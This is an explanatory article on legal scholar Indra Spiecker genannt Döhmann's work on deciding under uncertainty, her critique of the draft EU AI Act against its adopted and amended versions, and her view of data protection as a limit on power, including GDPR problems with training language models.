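# Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann on AI regulation, data protection and the EU AI Act

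## Who is Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, and how should the state decide when it lacks knowledge?

Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann is a German professor of public law who writes on digital technology, data protection and the regulation of risk. Since 2024 she has held the chair for the law of digitalisation at the University of Cologne. Her work on artificial intelligence (AI) builds on a question from her habilitation, the second thesis that traditionally qualifies German scholars for a professorship. In it she asked how the state may decide when it does not know what the consequences will be.

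### Career and advisory roles

Spiecker studied law in Bonn and Mainz and took a master's degree at Georgetown University in Washington. In 2000 she completed a doctorate at the University of Bonn on the legal effects of foreign judgments. She then worked at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn until 2007, when she completed her habilitation at the University of Osnabrück. The University of Cologne's *Curriculum Vitae* of April 2024 lists three chairs since then: Karlsruhe from 2008, where she also belonged to the computer science faculty, Frankfurt from 2013, and Cologne. In 2016 she became the first lawyer admitted to acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering.

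Spiecker also sat on the expert commission for the federal government's Third Gender Equality Report and co-wrote a statement on democracy and digitalisation for the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences. She has appeared as an expert before the Bundestag, the federal parliament. According to her University of Cologne profile, *Prof. Dr. Indra Spiecker gen. Döhmann, LL.M. (Georgetown Univ.)*, she advises governments, NGOs and companies, and represents clients before the Federal Constitutional Court, so she sometimes acts as counsel in the field she comments on.

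### The law in the background

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on processing data about identifiable people, and it has applied since 2018. Anyone who processes such data needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract. People can demand to see, correct or erase their data, and supervisory authorities can impose fines. Spiecker co-edits a German and an English commentary on the GDPR, which explain the law article by article.

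The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, Spiecker and A. Ebert analysed the draft that year, and the EU adopted it in 2024. It bans a few uses and permits high-risk systems, for example in hiring, credit or policing, only if they meet set requirements. Often the provider itself checks whether its system meets them, a process known as a conformity assessment.

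Informational self-determination is the right under the German constitution to decide, in principle, who may know and use one's personal data. The Federal Constitutional Court recognised it in 1983, in a case about a national census. Because the right is constitutional, a German statute that lets the state collect personal data must respect it.

### Kinds of not knowing

A decision-maker can lack knowledge in several ways. Under *risk*, she knows the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, as an insurer does with car accidents. Under *uncertain knowledge*, she knows what might go wrong, but the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, or the experts disagree. Under *ignorance*, some of the possible outcomes are unknown to everyone. *Die Entwicklung des Vorsorgeprinzips im Europarecht* (Kühn 2006), a history of the precautionary principle in European law, traces the principle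 to harms of this last kind: post-war industry damaged people and nature in ways that nobody had known about or could have foreseen.

In German law, the kind of ignorance affects how early the state may intervene. Spiecker sets out two models in the lecture text *Staatliche oder private Algorithmenregulierung?* (2021) ("state or private regulation of algorithms?"). One is danger prevention, the model used in police law. It requires a statement of probability, and therefore enough experience to support a forecast, so the state intervenes late. Police lawyers have a category for cases in which an officer only suspects a danger, but Spiecker considers it blurred and sees this as a sign that police law can hardly cope with fundamental uncertainty.

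The other model is precaution, which comes from technology and environmental law. Kühn finds the first express reference to it in Germany in the 1970s and a statutory version in the Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, which requires plant operators to take precautions against harmful effects on the environment. In Spiecker's account, this model gives the state more options when it lacks knowledge. If nobody knows where a technology is heading or what harm to expect, the legislature, and then the administration, may take far-reaching measures, up to a ban. She gives stem cell research as an example.

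Spiecker thinks AI meets the condition for precaution. She wrote that it was still entirely unclear how AI would affect society, rights and the economy, and that AI was developing so quickly and broadly that forecasts were nearly impossible. For instance, she asks whether AI will really be used everywhere or only in certain fields, where the consequences would be easier to contain. Because her argument rests on a lack of experience, it weakens for each use of AI on which experience accumulates, and Spiecker says only that the change to a describable, predictable state of affairs has "not yet" happened. Precaution may also no longer describe what the EU does. Vargas and De Gregorio, in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, argue that European digital policy is moving away from the precautionary principle and from its traditional focus on scientific evidence.

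Spiecker finds that precaution in this sense gives the state many grounds to regulate but hardly any duty to do so. No legal rule sets when a legislature must act, and she leaves the timing to politics.

### What economic models offer, and where they stop

Spiecker came to the subject partly through economics. Her March 2024 publication list (*Schriftenverzeichnis*, University of Cologne) includes a 2001 paper on the legal and economic requirements for state decisions under uncertainty, published in a volume on genetic engineering, and a 2004 paper on economic decision models in public law.

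Economics can give a public lawyer a reason to intervene. In the 2021 lecture, Spiecker finds all the standard causes of market failure in AI. One is the external effect, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides. The people whose data made an AI system possible are typically not the ones who profit from it, so a firm that weighs only its own costs and benefits will get the balance wrong, as would an authority that relies on the firm's figures.

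Decision theory also supplies a method, in which the authority lists its options and the possible results of each, multiplies the value of each result by its probability, and compares the totals. The same method can guide the search for evidence, since another study is worth commissioning only if it might change the decision enough to justify its cost and the delay. Even when the numbers are rough, the authority has to state its assumptions, which others can then challenge.

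Such a sum cannot settle the matter legally, though. It adds up gains and losses across people, so small gains for many can outweigh a grave injury to a few, but fundamental rights belong to each person separately. It also requires a probability for every outcome. Under uncertain knowledge, the authority has to set these probabilities by judgment, and under ignorance it cannot even list all the outcomes. A court that reviewed only the arithmetic would miss the judgments that determined the result.

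### The habilitation

This gap is the subject of Spiecker's habilitation, *Staatliche Entscheidungen unter Unsicherheit* ("state decisions under uncertainty"). According to the summary by its publisher, Mohr Siebeck, lawyers tend to treat decisions under uncertainty as exceptions and have done little research on their legal conditions. According to the German version of the summary, Spiecker thinks deciding without knowledge is becoming the normal case of state action.

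Her theory begins with how the state searches for information before a decision and when it stops. Stopping is a legal problem because an authority can always ask for one more study. While it waits, either the applicant cannot sell a product that may be harmless, or the public remains exposed to one that may be harmful. She then turns to measures that "construct" certainty, such as a limit value for a pollutant. The harm may rise gradually and nobody may know the exact curve, but the limit gives the plant operator and the inspector a number to work with.

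Uncertainty rules, which Spiecker calls *Unsicherheitsregeln*, then determine how whatever remains unknown affects the decision. A statute can have the authority treat a gap in the evidence as a risk, so that doubt counts against the product, or as an opportunity, so that doubt counts in its favour. Burden-of-proof rules have a similar effect. Arno Scherzberg, another German public lawyer who has written on uncertainty, discusses them alongside risk allocation and rules that adapt over time.

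The theory also changes what courts can usefully review. German law gives legislatures and authorities wide room for assessment, and a judge who knows no more than the authority cannot say whether its forecast was right. But the judge can check whether the authority looked for evidence, why it stopped looking, and whether it applied the correct uncertainty rule. This is why Spiecker gives weight to procedure and to the principle of proportionality, which requires a state measure to be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its purpose.

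The state can also make up for missing knowledge through information duties and later revision. Information duties place the work of providing information on whoever is best able to do it, usually the manufacturer. Spiecker points out that contract law already uses them to stop one side from exploiting what only it knows. Later revision lets the authority correct a mistake. German administrative law makes this possible by allowing the authority to attach a time limit, conditions or a right of withdrawal to a permit.

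Spiecker returned to these problems in a 2015 paper on state instruments for situations of ignorance and on self-regulation, and in a 2016 paper on legal strategies for evaluating ignorance. In 2017 she turned to the European level with "Uncertainty in EU technology regulation: How law making and law enforcing matters", which appeared in *The Rule of Law in the Technological Age*, a collection of policy papers edited by Weimer, Cseres and Eckes. The paper's subtitle covers both stages at which uncertainty has to be handled, drafting a rule and enforcing it.

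It is unclear whether the habilitation, *Staatliche Entscheidungen unter Unsicherheit*, has appeared as a book. The publication list of March 2024 gave 2024 as the year, but Mohr Siebeck later announced it for January 2025, then for September 2025. In December 2025 the bookseller Okian still listed it as forthcoming. In February 2026 a Munich law bookshop gave its publication date as 1 October 2025 and marked it "no longer available".

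### An example with numbers

The figures in this example are invented and are not Spiecker's. An authority must permit or ban a product that would bring benefits of €12 million a year. The product may also cause €100 million of damage in any year, and experts agree only that the yearly chance of this is between 1% and 20%. For simplicity, suppose that the true chance is either 1% or 20%, that both are equally likely, and that the authority plans for two years.

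Expected value narrowly favours a permit. The average chance of damage is 10.5%, so the expected damage is €10.5 million a year, against benefits of €12 million. If the authority gave the 20% figure a weight of 60% instead of 50%, the average would rise to 12.4%, and the expected damage would exceed the benefits, which would favour a ban.

Worst-case reasoning favours a ban from the start. At 20% the product loses €8 million a year on average, and a ban loses nothing.

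A revisable permit could let the manufacturer serve a tenth of the market in the first year, which would cut both the benefits and the possible damage to a tenth. The manufacturer would have to test the product during that year and report the results. The authority would then extend the permit to the whole market or withdraw it. The table gives the expected net benefit over both years in millions of euros.

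| Decision | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent permit | +22.0 | −16.0 | +3.0 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial year, and the tests reveal the true chance | +12.1 | −0.8 | +5.7 |
| Trial year without tests, withdrawal only after damage | +12.0 | −7.2 | +2.4 |

With good tests, the trial has the best average result and risks only a small loss. Without them, it does worse on average than a permanent permit. A year without an accident is weak evidence of safety, because even the dangerous version of the product goes a year without one four times out of five. After such a year, the authority should lower its estimate of the probability that the product is dangerous only from 50% to about 45%. Revising a decision later can make up for missing knowledge only if someone has a duty to produce that knowledge in the meantime.

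Someone who decides strictly by the worst case would still choose the ban, since zero is better than a loss of €0.8 million. A trial is also the wrong instrument where the first accident could be irreversible, for example with an organism that spreads once released. A German court could not strike down the ban merely because a trial burdens the manufacturer less. The ban would fail the necessity test only if a milder measure were equally effective, and the trial is not, because it leaves a tenth of the market exposed. The court would have to ask whether the ban's extra protection justifies the extra burden.

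### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the precautionary principle altogether. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) argues that the principle is incoherent because every option carries risks, including the precautions themselves. The book discusses DDT, for example. A ban protects wildlife but removes a means of fighting malaria, so a regulator who had to avoid every possible harm could neither permit DDT nor ban it. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, Sunstein recommends that regulators balance costs against benefits instead. The objection also applies to the table above. If the product were a medicine, the zeros in the row for the ban would be wrong, since some patients would go untreated, and a regulator reasoning from the worst case would have to compare the worst outcome of a ban with the worst outcome of allowing the product.

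Spiecker reviewed Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* in 2008 under the title "Vorsicht vor dem Vorsorgeprinzip", roughly "beware of the precautionary principle". The title restates his warning but does not show how far she shares it. Her later account of precaution implies a reply. The principle threatens paralysis only if it requires the state to prevent every conceivable harm, and for Spiecker it permits the state to act without requiring it to.

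This answers the charge of paralysis better than it answers Sunstein's other complaint, that the principle gives no direction. The uncertainty rules are meant to provide that direction. A legislature could decide, for instance, that doubt counts in favour of a drug for an untreatable disease and against a new food colouring. Sunstein might call this political choice arbitrary, but his own method involves a similar choice whenever the probabilities are unknown. In the example, a small change in the weights changed the result from a permit to a ban.

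The two positions may also be closer than the titles suggest. Kühn describes a strict and a minimal reading of the precautionary principle. The strict reading aims at zero risk and requires whoever is responsible for a measure to prove it completely harmless. The minimal reading allows intervention only against imminent, serious and irreversible harm, and only if the protection costs no more than the damage it prevents. Sunstein's criticism applies most strongly to the strict reading, since the minimal one already includes a cost-benefit test.

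## What does Spiecker find right and wrong in the EU AI Act?

Spiecker analysed the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act with Andreas Ebert, a researcher in Frankfurt and Karlsruhe, in *Die EU als Trendsetter weltweiter KI-Regulierung* ("the EU as a trendsetter for worldwide AI regulation") (Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann, 2021). They approve of the draft's approach but object to many of its details.

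The EU has changed the text twice since then. It made many amendments to the draft before adopting the Act in 2024, then amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Readers can therefore check which of the objections these changes addressed.

### What the draft got right

Ebert and Spiecker place the draft in the preventive tradition of technology law, which also includes the GDPR. Unlike the GDPR, the draft singles out particular uses as dangerous. For uses outside the bans and the high-risk list, it relied mainly on voluntary codes. Ebert and Spiecker consider its sector-by-sector approach a suitable way to create legal certainty.

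The draft also applied at an earlier stage than the GDPR does. Data protection law applies to whoever processes personal data, so a company that writes hiring software and sells it to employers may have few duties under it. The draft put the main duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, though not on individual programmers in larger projects. Ebert and Spiecker concede that the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity require much more of providers, but in return developers have to consider the law from the start.

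The draft's definition of AI was very broad. It covered software built with any technique on an annexed list, which included "statistical methods", so it included programs that computer scientists would probably not call AI. Ebert and Spiecker attribute this breadth to the draft's focus on what people can do with the software, whatever the technology behind it. The Commission could extend the list of techniques and the list of high-risk uses as technology changed.

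The adopted Act still lets the Commission update the list of high-risk uses, but it no longer contains the list of techniques. Schöbel (2025) quotes the adopted definition in *Der AI Act und die Wissenschaftsfreiheit*, a talk on academic freedom. It covers a "machine-based system" that works with varying degrees of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce its output. A program that only applies rules written by people falls outside the Act, however much the result matters to the person concerned.

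### The bans

The draft banned AI systems that used subliminal techniques to change people's behaviour, or that exploited weaknesses due to age or disability. Ebert and Spiecker welcome the aim and link it to "dark patterns", such as cookie banners designed to make people click "accept all". But they think the conditions greatly weaken the ban. The change in behaviour had to be material, which the draft did not define, and the provider had to have built the system for that purpose. Providers and users could deny both and shift responsibility to each other. The harm also had to be physical or psychological, so the ban might not have covered an app that persuaded lonely people to hand over their savings.

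The adopted Act meets most of this criticism. It covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, so a provider can no longer avoid the ban by denying intent. Its recitals count damage to financial interests as harm. The Act also protects people in a vulnerable social or economic situation, which partly meets Ebert and Spiecker's suggestion that the ban should apply to imbalances of power in general. However, the harm must now be "significant", which the draft did not require.

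The draft's ban on social scoring covered only public authorities. It prohibited them from rating people's trustworthiness by their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score led to unfavourable treatment that was disproportionate or unrelated to the original data. Ebert and Spiecker object that private companies also have power over people when they decide who gets a contract or access to a service. The ban in the adopted Act covers private companies too. It still requires a link between the score and unjustified treatment, which Ebert and Spiecker expected to be hard to prove, and the Act still treats credit scoring as a high-risk use instead of banning it.

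Ebert and Spiecker are harshest about live biometric identification, for instance a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a police list. The draft listed this as a prohibited practice, but the ban applied only to law enforcement use in publicly accessible spaces. Even there, police could use the technology to search for missing children, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in a long list of offences. Ebert and Spiecker conclude that there was in fact no ban, and they suspect the technology was listed among the prohibited practices for political reasons. They criticise the permitted purposes as too vague and the safeguards as barely specified. They also expect little from prior approval by a court, which they think often fails as a check.

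The adopted Act keeps the exceptions but tightens their conditions. Police may search for suspects only if the offence is listed and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the draft. They must assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand, register the system, and get approval from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. These rules address the complaint about vague safeguards, but not the objection that live identification deters people from exercising their freedoms, since someone on the way to a demonstration cannot know whether the cameras are running.

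The Omnibus left all these provisions unchanged and added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Ebert and Spiecker had criticised the draft's labelling duty for deepfakes as not specific enough and pointed to California, which banned deepfakes of politicians in the 60 days before an election. The EU has not adopted such a rule, but the new bans avoid the weakness that Ebert and Spiecker saw in the manipulation ban, because a provider is liable even without intent if the system foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards.

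### High-risk systems and self-assessment

The draft's list of high-risk uses included lie detectors for police, border and migration authorities. Ebert and Spiecker argue that such a listing indirectly legalises highly problematic uses, because a system that meets the requirements may be sold. This overstates the legal effect, since a recital in the draft said that listing a system as high-risk did not make its use lawful under other rules, and it mentioned polygraphs by name. The adopted Act keeps both the recital and the listing. The argument is stronger as a political prediction, because a government that wants lie detectors at the border can now point to an EU procedure for approving them.

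Ebert and Spiecker's broadest criticism concerns the conformity assessment. For most high-risk systems, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the legal requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to examine the system before it goes on sale. The draft required an outside body only for biometric systems, and only if the provider had not applied harmonised standards or common EU specifications. Ebert and Spiecker find this unconvincing because high-risk systems can, by definition, do people serious and irreversible harm. They also predict that enforcement will fall considerably short, because self-regulation is only as good as the checks that accompany it, and AI systems are complex and hard to check.

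They praise the fines as an impressive incentive, but a fine deters only if the provider expects someone to notice the violation. Suppose, with invented figures, that proper testing costs a provider €400,000 and the fine for skipping it is €5 million. On these two sums alone, skipping the tests is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a fine is below 8%.

The maximum fines have also changed since the draft, which set them at €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices and poor training data, and €20 million or 4% for other violations. *Ein bedeutender Schritt in der KI-Regulierung* (2025), an overview by the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives the adopted maximums as €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices and €15 million or 3% for most other violations, so the maximum for poor training data has halved.

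In the draft's recitals, the Commission justified relying on self-assessment by arguing that professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the risks of AI in fields such as hiring, so outside assessment should remain limited at first. It is still limited five years later. According to the Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only ones on the list of high-risk uses that can require an outside body. The adopted Act gives providers more discretion than the draft did, because a provider may now conclude that a listed system is not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register such systems, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council refused and only simplified the registration.

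### Rights and supervision

Ebert and Spiecker found it irritating that the draft AI Act, which was meant to protect individuals, gave no rights to the people whom AI assesses and steers. A rejected applicant could not demand anything from the provider, and the draft did not make it easier to prove a violation or its consequences in court. They wanted the EU to adopt tools from the GDPR, such as lawsuits by associations and compensation for non-material harm.

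The adopted Act allows anyone to complain to a supervisory authority and gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. It also falls under the EU directive on representative actions, which allows consumer associations to sue. Proving a claim remains difficult. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made this easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A revised directive on product liability covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes it easier to prove a defect. It provides compensation for injury, property damage and lost data, so it does not help an applicant rejected by an AI system.

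The draft left supervision to national authorities, with a European board to advise them. Ebert and Spiecker criticised it for lacking a binding procedure for settling disputes between authorities, which data protection authorities have. They expected contradictory decisions, strategic behaviour by the industry and, at worst, a race to the bottom. The draft let the Commission decide when one member state objected to another's measure against a system, but this does not help if an authority takes no action, as would happen in a race to the bottom.

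The Omnibus goes further by making the AI Office, a part of the Commission, the only supervisor for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A hiring tool that a start-up builds on another company's model remains under national supervision. The AI Office can inspect business premises, order companies to give it access to their systems and impose fines. It must respond within four months if a national authority asks it to look into a case.

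| Criticism of the 2021 draft | State of the law in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation ban ignores economic harm | Financial harm counts if it is significant | Met |
| Manipulation ban requires a material change in behaviour | Condition remains, but intent is no longer necessary | Partly met |
| Social scoring ban covers only authorities | Ban also covers private companies | Met |
| Ban on live biometric identification is no real ban | Exceptions remain, under stricter conditions | Partly met |
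| Emotion recognition by private companies is not high-risk | High-risk, and mostly banned at work and in education | Met |
| High-risk list in effect legalises lie detectors | Lie detectors are still on the list | Left |
| Most providers assess themselves | Unchanged, with more discretion for providers | Left |
| People affected have no rights | Complaints, explanations and representative actions, but no easier proof | Partly met |
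| National authorities lack binding coordination | AI Office supervises some systems alone | Partly met |
| Member states may exempt public bodies from fines | Unchanged | Left |

The EU moved away from Ebert and Spiecker's position on sensitive data. The draft allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data, for instance on health or ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Ebert and Spiecker doubted that the public interest in this was substantial enough, partly because the provider keeps the findings and can use them for other products. The Omnibus declares the public interest substantial and extends the permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems and models.

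### Later statements and the opposite criticism

The 2021 article does not discuss general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because the Commission's draft had no rules on them. Searches found no later statements by Spiecker on these models, the adopted Act or its implementation in Germany, though some may exist. The Science Media Center, a German service that puts journalists in touch with researchers, has a profile of her, but the experts at its 2026 briefing on the Act were Patrick Glauner, Philipp Hacker and Christiane Wendehorst. Her criticism of the draft may not be her view of the current law, since the legislators have met several of her points.

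Many other critics think the Act demands too much of companies. Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), said in the Science Media Center's *AI Act Endspurt* (2024) that the Act fits badly with existing rules on medical devices, banking, lending and insurance. Hacker and Robert Kilian developed this criticism in *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025). The white paper, which draws on interviews, finds that small and medium-sized firms often struggle to work out which rules apply to a product and how to show that they comply with all of them. Kilian has also spoken for the industry, representing the German AI association in *Stellungnahme KI VO* (2026), his statement to the Bundestag.

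The two criticisms conflict less than they seem to. Hacker and Kilian's main examples are regulated sectors, where a medical device manufacturer, for example, already faces outside checks and may have to document the same risk twice. Ebert and Spiecker worry most about uses such as hiring, policing and social benefits, where self-assessment is often the only check before a system goes into use. The EU could remove the manufacturer's duplicate duties and still require an outside assessment of hiring software. Both sides also complain about unclear rules, which Ebert and Spiecker think encourage competition that does not necessarily reward quality and responsibility.

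The main disagreement is about cost. Ebert and Spiecker think the draft often made too many concessions to economic interests. But an outside assessment would take a small provider time and money, and require qualified assessors, whom the EU has been slow to designate. So far the legislators have listened more to the companies. The Omnibus moves machinery largely out of the Act and into the sectoral law on machinery, lets the Commission limit duties that other product laws already cover, and simplifies documentation for smaller firms. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

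### Enforcement up to late 2026

Ebert and Spiecker's forecast of an enforcement deficit mainly concerned high-risk systems, for which it cannot be tested yet. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until these duties apply, no authority can penalise a provider under the Act for a careless self-assessment.

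The reasons for the delay lend the forecast some support. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, technical standards were missing and national authorities were set up late. Ebert and Spiecker had complained that the EU learned little from the mistakes of data protection law when it designed enforcement, and five years later much of the enforcement system was still not ready.

Old systems also benefit from the new dates. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This is stricter than the rule for private users, but an agency that buys risk-scoring software in 2027 could still use it for more than two years before the requirements apply. Ebert and Spiecker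 had warned that control of the state's own AI would be weak, and they cited China's social scoring as a reason to take the problem seriously.

Member states had to name the authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany missed the deadline because its governing coalition had collapsed in late 2024, according to the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. A ministry draft of September 2025 made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, the central authority. The government had also considered the federal data protection commissioner for high-risk systems. According to the Weizenbaum-Institut, a research institute in Berlin, the ministry argued that data protection authorities lacked experience with product regulation, and it wanted to avoid splitting responsibilities.

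It avoided this only in part. The cabinet adopted the bill in February 2026. According to *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), a summary by the German AI association KI Bundesverband, the financial regulator BaFin is responsible for AI in finance, and 16 state authorities are responsible for fields such as education and social services. At the Science Media Center briefing, Hacker praised the attempt to give companies a single point of contact. But for pupils and benefit claimants, supervision depends on the state they live in, so the coordination problem that Ebert and Spiecker expected between countries could also arise within Germany.

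The bill also allows a company to test a system under real conditions if the authority does not answer its application within 30 days. In the terms of Spiecker's habilitation, this is an uncertainty rule that favours the company. Its effect depends on staffing, because an overloaded authority will approve tests it has never examined.

At the Bundestag's hearing on the bill in March 2026, Sombetzki called for an effective complaints system so that people could use their rights under the Act (*Stellungnahme KI VO*, 2026). Bitkom, the digital industry's association, said in its statement *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) that the Bundestag planned to pass the bill on 11 June 2026, ten months after the EU's deadline.

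## Why does Spiecker treat data protection as a limit on power, and what follows for AI?

In Spiecker's view, data protection law should limit power as well as protect privacy, because whoever holds data about people can predict and steer them. Ebert and Spiecker wanted the AI Act to borrow rights and remedies from the GDPR.

### From knowledge to power

Spiecker makes the argument for general readers in a 2020 essay for Forschung Frankfurt, Goethe University's research magazine. Its title quotes a common remark, "Ich habe nichts zu verbergen" ("I have nothing to hide"). She writes that many people who say this see it differently once someone asks to look at their payslip, credit card statement or medicine cabinet. People also tell their best friend different things than they tell their boss or insurance broker.

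Automated processing takes this choice away from them. Someone who uses an app usually gives data to its operator and the telecoms provider, often to the app store, and, on an Android phone, to the company behind the operating system. Most app providers reserve the right to pass the data on, and various laws let authorities demand it. Data brokers then combine data from many sources. In the end, the user doesn't know who has the data or what they have inferred from it.

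This knowledge is worth money in a negotiation. In an invented example, a guest would pay up to €140 for a hotel room. A hotel that knows nothing about its guests charges everyone €100, which leaves this guest €40 better off. If the hotel learns the guest's limit from data, it can ask for €135. The guest still agrees freely, but gains only €5 and never learns why. Spiecker mentions customers who see higher prices because they use an Apple laptop, and hotel guests who pay more because they come from a notorious neighbourhood. She adds that lawyers still dispute whether personalised prices are legally objectionable, and that a bank has good reasons to find out about a borrower.

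Spiecker extends the argument from prices to democracy using the Constitutional Court's 1983 census judgment. The court reasoned that people who do not know what others know about them become unsure how to behave. Someone who expects the authorities to record their attendance at a demonstration may stay at home, and a democracy needs citizens who take part. Spiecker describes the problem as a loss of "equality of arms", since one side knows more and can also hide how much it knows. She uses the same reasoning against the charge that data protection is paternalistic. In her view, the law enables people to form and express a will of their own rather than telling them what is good for them.

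The court reasoned in part that observation changes behaviour, which is an empirical claim. Spiecker and several colleagues, including Gerrit Hornung, examined it in an exploratory user survey, which the University of Cologne lists under 2022. Such surveys record what people say they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. The argument from bargaining power does not depend on this claim, because the hotel guest loses money without changing any behaviour.

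### When the data come from other people

Data protection law developed in response to the danger that someone assembles scattered facts about a person into a complete picture. Spiecker thinks modern data analysis increasingly works without such pictures, by assigning people to groups and assessing them by the group's characteristics. She says that in some cases in the EU, including in Germany, this determines prices, access to jobs and training, or medical treatment.

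In Spiecker's deliberately absurd example, an employer does not want to hire divorced people, and 90% of divorced people but only 5% of everyone else have index fingers longer than their middle fingers. If 20 of 100 applicants are divorced, rejecting everyone with a longer index finger excludes 18 of the 20, along with 4 of the other 80, without the employer asking anyone about marriage. Large data sets make such substitutes easy to find. Her more realistic examples are a taste for a certain television series, which correlates with poor credit, and frequent driving at night, which can make car insurance more expensive.

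The GDPR's individual rights do little for the four applicants who were never divorced. If they ask for their data, they receive a correct finger measurement, so there is nothing to rectify. The harm comes from the correlation, which the employer learned from other people's data, and Spiecker notes that people mostly have no right to see such aggregated data. Withholding consent would not have helped either, as long as enough other people gave theirs.

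The GDPR still covers some group judgments. Once the employer writes "probably divorced" next to a name, the label is itself personal data. Protection is weakest earlier, when a company has a trained model but has not yet applied it to anyone. To close this gap and prevent collective harms, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, want to tie the model itself to a purpose. A company could not then sort job applicants with a model trained for medical research.

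In Forschung Frankfurt, Spiecker proposes that whoever uses an algorithm should have to show that it does not discriminate, and keep checking while it is in use. She would reverse the burden of proof and introduce lump-sum damages to make violations unprofitable. She also wants responsibility to extend to the company behind the software and even to the individual programmer, whom the draft AI Act largely spared. Her reason is that the law relies on individuals to enforce their rights, and people cannot challenge a decision if they do not know how it was made. The proposal would be hard to apply as it stands, because almost any criterion correlates with membership in some group. Legislators would first have to say which groups count and how large a difference matters, and Spiecker herself calls for rules that separate discrimination from legitimate distinctions.

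### The two GDPR commentaries

Spiecker's most detailed work on data protection is in two legal commentaries she co-edited. The German *Großkommentar Datenschutzrecht* (2019) covers the GDPR and the federal data protection act in 1,474 pages. She edited it with Hornung and Spiros Simitis, a pioneer of German data protection law, and it succeeds his earlier commentary. A second edition was in preparation in March 2024. The English article-by-article commentary on the GDPR (2023), which she edited with Vagelis Papakonstantinou, Hornung and Paul de Hert, runs to 1,211 pages. Her University of Cologne profile calls it the first major GDPR commentary in English, although Kuner, Bygrave and Docksey had published one with Oxford University Press in 2020.

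Other contributors wrote the sections on most articles. Spiecker wrote the German introduction with Hornung and Simitis. She and Hornung wrote the English introduction and the section on Article 1 in both books. Article 1 states the GDPR's aims. It protects people's fundamental rights and freedoms, "in particular" the right to data protection, and this breadth supports a reading of data protection that goes beyond secrecy. It also forbids member states to restrict the movement of personal data within the EU in the name of data protection, so the law has served the internal market from the start.

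She was the sole author of the sections on Articles 63 to 68 in the German commentary and 63 to 67 in the English one. These articles govern how national authorities reach a common position. Many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads the cases against them. If other authorities object to its draft decision and it does not accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, makes a binding decision. In 2021, after such a decision, the Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million. It had planned a fine of between €30 million and €50 million.

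### A public post becomes training data

Spiecker turned to AI in *AI and Data Protection* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook. She explains that data protection law regulates both the data that developers use to train, improve and control an AI system and the use of AI on certain data. She expected parts of the AI Act to overlap with the GDPR, which would continue to apply and remain "a guiding regulatory tool". The chapter also surveys the principles that AI developers must follow.

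Language models are hard to reconcile with several of these principles. Suppose a woman wrote on a public forum in 2019, under her own name, that she had lost her job and was taking antidepressants. A company now copies the forum to train a language model. Her post is personal data even though anyone can read it, so the company needs a legal ground for using it. It will probably claim a "legitimate interest", which requires that the processing is necessary and that her interests do not outweigh the company's. The remark about antidepressants is health data, which the law protects more strictly. The company can argue that she made it public herself, but that argument would fail for a post in which her brother mentions her medication.

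The GDPR also requires a specified purpose and forbids later uses incompatible with that purpose. The woman wanted advice from other members of the forum. A company that builds a general-purpose model cannot say what customers will do with it, and "training AI" describes a technique more than a purpose.

A vague purpose also weakens data minimisation, the rule that a company may process only the data it needs, because almost any text is useful to a model that is supposed to answer any question. The French data protection authority accepts that a large training set can still comply with the rule. A company can leave out sensitive websites or remove names and addresses before training.

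Transparency fails for a more practical reason. The company has to inform people even if it got their data from someone else, unless the effort would be disproportionate. Because the forum has millions of users, the company will put a notice on its own website, which the woman has no reason to visit. She could object to the training, but she does not know about it.

Finally, personal data must be accurate. If the model generates the false claim that the woman's employer dismissed her for theft, the company cannot look up and correct a false entry, because the model stores patterns rather than a file on her. The company can block answers that contain her name, or retrain the model at great expense. Deleting her post from the training data does not remove what the model has already learned from it.

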